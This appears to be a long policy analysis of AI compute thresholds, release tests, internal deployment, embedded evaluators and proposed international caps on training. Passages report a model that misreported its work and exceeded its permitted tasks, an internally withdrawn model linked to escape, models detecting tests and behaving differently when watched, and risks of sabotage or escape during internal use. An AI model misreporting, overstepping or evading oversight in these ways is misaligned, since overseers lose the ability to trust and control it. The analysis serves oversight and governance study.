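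Few known models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York law. In the 2026 table, only xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are estimated to exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition. The table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or most of the other leading closed models of 2026, so the small number known so far does not show that the American laws held developers back.

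### Why the data do not allow a bunching test

Epoch AI's lists give counts of models but no estimate of what the distribution would look like without the thresholds, and there are few cases to base one on. Suppose a smooth curve predicted four models just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Chance would produce eight or more about one time in 20, so even twice the predicted number would not be convincing evidence of an effect. If the curve predicted 40, an excess of just over a quarter would be equally unusual.

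The estimates are also too imprecise. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its mid-2025 list and at 3.8 × 10²⁶ in the 2026 table, an increase of about sixfold that moved the model across the American threshold. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI included the model in the mid-2025 list by assuming it used 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as its predecessor, because it performed better.

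Errors of this size can hide a real cluster. Suppose ten developers all stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and nine out of ten estimates are within a factor of 3 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero on a logarithmic scale, about four of the ten models will appear to be above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Another source of error makes displacement in particular harder to find. When a developer reveals too little about its training, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from the model's test scores. In trials on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵. If a developer stayed under the threshold and made up the difference by distillation, its model would score well for its compute, so this method would tend to place it above the threshold.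 For the same reason, Epoch AI did not use scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation for each answer.

The figures are also not missing at random. In 2023, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 44 of the 70 notable base models (models with their own training run). In the 2026 table, most of the recent models with figures come from Chinese developers that publish the parameters and have trouble getting chips. A cluster below 10²⁵ FLOP among these models could be due to American export controls rather than the AI Act.

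The European Commission could count models on both sides of 10²⁵ FLOP more accurately than outside researchers can, at least among companies that serve Europe. The AI Act requires documentation for general-purpose models that includes the computation used in training, and the Commission can ask to see it. The 30% error the Commission tolerates would still make any cluster very close to the threshold harder to detect.

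### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. It also relies on long reasoning when it responds, which takes more computation per answer. This is the pattern we would expect if a training threshold had led developers to shift compute from training to use.

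Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the change without mentioning regulation. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything that followed (post-training). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to teach models to reason during post-training. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it required much less additional compute because post-training was so small.

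Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These figures are rough, and the saving varies from one test to another.

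This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it did, since it had enough money to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a model that large takes a lot of carefully designed data and many experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a smaller model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

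All of this is inference by outsiders, and OpenAI may have had reasons it did not publish. The thresholds are better evidence against a legal motive. Epoch AI's 2026 table puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times the European threshold. That estimate is labelled "Speculative", which means it could be wrong by a factor of 30. If it is roughly right, the reduction did not spare OpenAI any duties under the AI Act, and a company trying to avoid them would have cut much further.

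The reduction may have taken OpenAI below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the timing doesn't fit a response to that threshold. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 largely while President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It released the smaller GPT-5 after the order's repeal and before California's law took effect. OpenAI could have been preparing for future state laws, but Epoch AI's account contains no evidence of that.

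Reasoning models as a group also predate the European duties, since OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, almost a year before the duties began. The AI Act was already law by then, so OpenAI could have been preparing for it, as weapons designers did when they hurried through their large tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. However, Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If so, o1 was over the European threshold before its reasoning training began.

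OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and scaling it further would then be as expensive as scaling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

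The public record does not yet confirm that prediction. A September 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either companies are keeping larger runs secret or growth has slowed. If it has slowed, the thresholds are an unlikely cause, because Grok 4 is already at 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one, and a developer that far above both has no legal reason to stop there.

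### What staying below a threshold is worth

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If complying with a law cost $5 million per model, an invented figure, that would be 1% of Grok 4's training cost. To avoid the European duties, xAI would have had to cut the model's training compute by 98%.

For a developer near the threshold, the choice is different. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million, so the same $5 million would add about 70% to the cost of a run that barely crosses the line. The developer also loses little by stopping short. In the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, where loss falls with the 0.15 power of compute, going from 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP down to 10²⁵ increases a model's loss by

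1.2^0.15 − 1 = 2.8%

Going from 5 × 10²⁶ down to 10²⁵ increases it by 80%.

Any displacement should therefore appear first among smaller developers whose best models would otherwise use slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training. The most prominent companies are the least likely to shrink a flagship model because of these laws. A company that already has one model above the threshold also gains less from keeping a second one below it, since it can reuse its testing procedures and much of its paperwork.

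French employers had a stronger reason to stay small than AI developers have to stay below a compute threshold. A firm with a modest payroll faces continuing costs once it reaches 50 employees. An AI developer near the threshold may expect to cross it within a year or two as its models grow, so staying below often only delays the crossing.

### Models withheld from Europe

Technology companies have withheld AI products from Europe and blamed regulation, but the best-known cases concern laws that don't set compute thresholds. Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union. Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Axios reported that the dispute was over privacy law and whether the company could train on its European users' material.

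Meta's choice of which models to withhold from Europe also suggests that the compute threshold was not the reason. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, excluded Europeans from using the versions that read images, the larger of which had 90 billion parameters. Two months earlier, Meta had made Llama 3.1 405B available in Europe, although that model was well over the threshold. If the threshold had been the problem, Meta would have withheld the 405B model first.

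Apple delayed several AI features on European iPhones in 2024 and cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The delay is some evidence of the burden of European regulation in general, but not of how compute thresholds affect training. A developer's statement that it had sized a model to stay under a threshold would be much better evidence, though a company that had done so would have little reason to announce it.

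### What would show displacement

An excess of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP would be stronger evidence that developers were responding to the threshold if it appeared only after August 2025, came with a gap just above the threshold, and was limited to developers that serve Europe. Without such comparisons, a cluster can mislead. Soviet nuclear tests clustered at 40 and 88 kilotons, although no treaty set a limit at either size.

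Epoch AI's records from 2010 to 2024 could provide a baseline. Over that period, the distribution of training compute relative to the largest run of the time was fairly consistent, with a few very large models and many smaller ones. In late 2026 the European threshold is 2% of the largest known run. Researchers could compare the number of models near that threshold with the number near 2% of the largest run in earlier years, when no law treated models of that size differently.

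A change in the threshold would provide a stronger test. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee studied Japanese fuel-economy rules that set easier targets for heavier cars. Car makers added weight to reach the next class, and when the government changed the classes, the clusters of cars moved to the new boundaries. Lawmakers may well move the AI thresholds too. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to be ready to update the values or replace the measure. If Europe raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and a cluster of models below 10²⁵ then disappeared, efficiency progress or a shortage of chips would be unlikely to explain the change.

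The growing number of large models will make such tests easier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. That would be enough to detect a moderate excess or gap, but only if more developers disclose their compute. More models will also be so far above 10²⁵ that the threshold no longer affects their developers' choices.

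A single company's records could settle the question sooner than statistics. The clearest evidence would be that a developer with plenty of chips cut a planned training run to just under the threshold and used the compute it saved for distillation or inference. DeepSeek's next large model could also provide evidence. If the company obtains many more chips and again trains with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, a chip shortage will no longer explain the figure.

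## Safety tests before release, and work that stays inside the company

Release tests measure what a model can do, unlike compute thresholds, which count the operations used to train it. A developer or a law names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, and testers measure how well the model does it. If the result is above a set level, the developer must add safeguards or delay the release. During a delay, the developer can still use the model internally. It can also build capabilities that the test does not measure, or relax the threshold if it wrote it.

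### How a release test works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability in dangerous fields. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

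On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools and kept many training and evaluation jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed the model as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

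The threshold therefore imposed duties without stopping the release, as those in the AI laws do. Help Net Security reports that the required monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. The company that would pay for a delay therefore often also assesses whether the delay is necessary.

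### From release to internal deployment

If a rule applies only at release, a company that holds a model back loses sales but can still use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such use. In June 2026 it said that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it.

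A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. If the 26% were a share of the time that research takes, and Claude did that part instantly, the research would go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

The real effect could be smaller, because the work still takes some time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead. Either way, the figures show that internal use is valuable, but they don't show that release tests increased it, because a company would want to automate its own research even if it released every model as soon as training finished.

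Companies kept models inside for different reasons in the main cases of 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, most likely as a precaution. Dario Amodei later cited the model as evidence that advanced AI carries real risks for the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It is less clear whether a test result required the restriction or Anthropic chose it. This is also only partly a case of internal deployment, because approved outsiders can use the model too.

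Test results clearly led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company announced the decision on 28 September, having planned to release the model in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for. The tests measured behaviour rather than dangerous capability, and OpenAI had set the standard itself. It also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

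OpenAI kept the work behind the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company hopes to put the same base model (the model after pre-training) through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. OpenAI therefore lost a product and some time because of the test, but not the capability it had gained in pre-training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions safety reports the company has since published on GPT-6.2.

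On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned that the others could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). It is unclear whether OpenAI held the model back because of safety, cost or timing. A safety test before release would not apply to the papers, although publishing them puts some of the model's capability to use outside the company.

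In July OpenAI disclosed that it had also withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use because of misbehaviour, and it later redeployed the model inside the company with better safeguards, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. No law required the withdrawal. One OpenAI employee said it came "at expense to internal acceleration", which suggests that staff found the model useful.

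None of these cases shows that a company built a model for internal use because release had become harder. Companies have always used models internally before releasing them. The tests would have displaced development if they had lengthened the gap between first internal use and release, or led companies to leave more models unreleased. Outsiders usually can't see when internal use began, so they can't measure the gap.

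Internal use of AI models matters for safety even if pre-release tests don't lead companies to keep more work inside. Several incidents in 2026 arose while companies were testing or training models, and a test just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

### What laws require before release

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also review whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model "extensively internally". New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical wording. California also requires the largest developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

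Transformer finds these duties weak. The reports are private because companies opposed an earlier version of the bill that would have made them public. A single adviser reviews them, and the governor cannot order a company to change what it does. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, points out that the laws do not require safety practices to meet "any minimum bar for quality". Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate. New York could go further because its financial regulator will be able to issue more detailed rules.

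The European Union's compute-based duties can also begin before release. But the AI Act governs models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear what it requires for a model that never leaves the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. When announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The company can change those practices because they are voluntary.

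Amodei called for stronger rules in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder reports that he compares models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they ship. An inspection just before release would not cover earlier use inside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the incidents of 2026 to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. Preventing such harm takes rules for internal use as well as for release. Amodei's list includes automated research, which is mainly a risk of internal use, so a law based on his proposal could cover that risk if the tests came early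 enough.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model could sabotage its successor or escape control during internal use. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Testers can't judge from the finished model whether the company monitors all its internal uses or how it reacts to a warning. Apollo sells monitoring and evaluation services, so it stands to gain from earlier outside testing, but the incidents of 2026 support its argument about timing.

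METR took a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In May, METR (2026) also published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. That argument covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, from a period when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. By August, Claude led 26%, so an outside review of internal use can go out of date within months.

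In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to admit evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes six people with company computers and office space. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain closed to them. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

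| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

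Evaluators at the upper two levels can publicly dispute a redaction, though they can't reveal what Anthropic removed.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. The companies fear leaks to competitors, and evidence of risk can also be a trade secret. They also choose their own evaluators, who may fear losing access if they are too critical.

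OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but their access falls short of what Altman promised. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

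These arrangements make internal deployment partly visible, but they don't limit it. An evaluator can report that a company is using a dangerous model internally, but under Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements, the company decides whether to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

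### Safety cases before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why a test result is evidence of safety, not just report whether it exceeds a threshold.

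In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that this requirement should apply earlier, so that developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and an alarm that automatically pauses a run. Full safety cases are not yet a working standard, and OpenAI described them as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

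OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) addressed that gap. The company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet. Once employees use the model for real work, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring, which covers every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a dangerous loss of control over a model").

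If a company had to pass the same review before internal use as before release, it couldn't avoid review by keeping a model internal. OpenAI's stages come closer to requiring the same review than any law does, but its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the standard is particularly high for models it releases to users. A model could therefore still be good enough for employees and not for customers. Some difference is reasonable, since a company can watch its employees' use more closely. But employees, unlike customers, can give a model access to the company's code and infrastructure.

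### From tested to untested capability

A test result describes how a model performs in a particular set-up. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. It scored 62.7% in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in a second one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models.

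ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but a test of cyber skills could show the same kind of gap. If its threshold were 80%, the same model would be under the limit in one set-up and over it in the other. The standard set-up is right for comparing models, but the higher-scoring one matters more for judging danger, because an attacker would use whatever works. A developer has good reason to look for the best set-up when a high score brings publicity, but much less if it would cause a delay.

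The number of attempts matters in the same way. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A developer could therefore add tools, memory or repeated attempts after the test and make the product more capable than the version it tested. That would be displacement if the developer did it because of the test. Developers also make these improvements for ordinary commercial reasons, and there is no good evidence that any of them timed one to avoid a threshold. Testing again after major changes would deal with the problem whatever the developer's motive.

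Tests can also miss how a model behaves in longer use. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that single-question tests may not reveal what happens as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first and then help after the user rephrases it several times.

A harder problem is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of detecting that a conversation was artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios, according to the Greek news site LiFO. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but never does when it detects a test. If it detects 13% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 8.7%, a small error, but if it detects 90%, they will measure only 1%. The error would be larger still if the scenarios most likely to cause misbehaviour were also the easiest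 to detect as tests.

The error can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this may be because of what the models believed the tests were for. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

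OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by having the tested model continue real conversations while a second model simulates the responses of any software the first one uses. Inconsistencies in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. Developers must also keep updating their tests, because newer models may easily detect artificial scenarios that older models did not.

Rare failures are difficult to find with any fixed test. A developer that runs 300 independent tests without a failure can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents that search for situations in which a model misbehaves, adjusting each attempt based on the last. This search finds failures more efficiently, but it does not show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

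### From strict commitments to loose ones

A company can also change a limit it set for itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which give outsiders more information but do not stop development.

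This differs from the other two shifts because the limit itself changed, so development did not have to move elsewhere. The new condition resembles the escalator clause of 1930, which also made a limit depend on what rivals built. The naval powers had to negotiate that clause with one another, but Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone. Other developers have the same freedom. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) shows that at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the company's own leaders or governing bodies decide what to do when a model reaches a warning level.

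Companies still paused work after Anthropic weakened its pledge. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and in September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Both pauses followed incidents, though the first also followed the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. They show that a company will sometimes accept a delay just after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to apply before anything had gone wrong, when competition makes a pause hardest to justify.

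A pause by one company can make it easier for another to wait. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. Anthropic's new policy similarly ties a pause to the company's lead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before making models more capable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, lists perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one possible basis for the thresholds. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, so a threshold based on it would also cover models that a company never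 intends to sell. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or what developers would have to do to pass it.

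## Proposed international caps on AI training

Several groups want international agreements that would go further than today's AI laws by prohibiting training above a set amount of computation. No government has adopted one. A ban would give developers a much stronger reason to look for substitutes, because they could no longer exceed the limit by doing more paperwork.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political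 will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Many of these are free to download, so the draft does not ban using them, but it bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For Grok 4, the largest known model, that would be 0.02% of the original training compute.

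A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Each of the other main provisions closes a different way around the cap:

| Provision | Channel it would close |
|---|---|
| Limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training | Improving models that predate the treaty |
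| List of approved methods for runs above 10²² FLOP | Getting more capability from a permitted amount of compute |
| Register of clusters with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent | Training in undeclared facilities |
| Tracking of new AI chips from factory to data centre | Building up a hidden stock |
| Inspectors, cameras and sensors in data centres | Training on chips declared for inference |
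| Limits on research | Efficiency progress, training spread over many small sites, and new kinds of AI that need few chips |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At optimistic efficiency, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners of unregistered clusters could therefore run small experiments, but a prohibited training run would be impractically slow. The draft treats chips in separate places as one cluster if fast links connect them, and also limits a cluster's total memory.

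The draft would let existing models go on answering questions, which leaves a large opening for further development, as the test ban did by allowing simulation. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that extra inference could raise a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the level of one trained with 10²⁷, since scores level off, but he would still allow for some gain when setting a cap. Distillation from older, larger models would also remain possible. The draft counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation the larger model uses to generate training data apparently would not count. Inspectors could refuse to approve distillation, but only for runs above 10²² FLOP.

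The treaty's technical body could also exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exemptions would reduce the benefits lost to the ban, but they would give developers a reason to present a general model as a specialised one.

### Caps in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which specify a cap. The four are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). The last of these would build limits into the chips themselves.

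| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors above (FLOP) | Bans clusters faster than (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

The proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000, largely because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the training compute of Grok 4. It would not have stopped any known model, so a plan with this cap would initially rely on its licences. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop every leading developer from training a successor to its current models.

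The speed limits in the last column can matter more than the caps. A cluster running constantly at full speed would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under Miotti's limit, but less than four months under Aguirre's.

### How long a cap would hold

Because of efficiency progress, a fixed cap eventually permits what it was meant to prevent. If a dangerous capability needs *D* FLOP today, the cap is *C*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the cap holds for

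log(*D*/*C*) / log(*g*) years

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also from MIRI, reports estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴, the cap blocks it for 4.2 years at the low estimate and 1.1 years at the high one.

| Compute needed today, relative to the cap | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
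| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

Making the cap ten times stricter delays the capability in this example by about two more years if progress is slow, but only about seven months if it is fast. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could legally train a model with that capability from the start.

When the capability needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would still have to train the model in a registered data centre, where inspectors could notice the training run and refuse to allow it. But 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and the requirement would fall to that level about eight months later at the low estimate and two months later at the high one. A developer could then train the model on a cluster that nobody monitors.

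### Why the estimates of progress differ

The low estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' study of how well language models predict text. That measure misses much of what developers have gained from training models to reason. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that reasoning improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If a gain that large came in the same year as the usual threefold improvement, the combined gain would be thirtyfold.

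Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the average rate. An estimate over a short period that includes such a breakthrough will be much higher than a long-run average.

Estimates based on test scores can also include the benefit of learning from stronger models. The right rate for a cap may therefore depend on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. A high rate is more plausible if developers can train on that model's answers, but a lower rate seems a better guide if it doesn't exist yet.

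### Would a cap slow efficiency progress?

A cap would make efficiency more valuable, because better methods would be the only legal way to train a more capable model. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips suggests that developers respond to such pressure, though most of the company's savings likely had other causes.

But research also needs computation. Researchers usually try a new method on small models and then check whether it still works on larger ones. Under the MIRI draft they could not check above 10²⁴ FLOP, so they would struggle to find methods that help only at large scale. Investors would have less reason to fund research if companies could not use the results in bigger models. Small experiments would remain possible, since 16 H100s can complete about 50 runs of 10²² FLOP in a year.

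A strict cap would probably slow progress overall and shift research towards methods that work on small models, which are the methods most useful for getting around the cap. No government has tried such a cap, so there is no direct evidence about which effect would be larger. Even if the cap halved the pace of progress, it would last only twice as long. In the example, that would be 8.4 years at the low estimate and just over two years at the high one.

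### The dispute over restricting research

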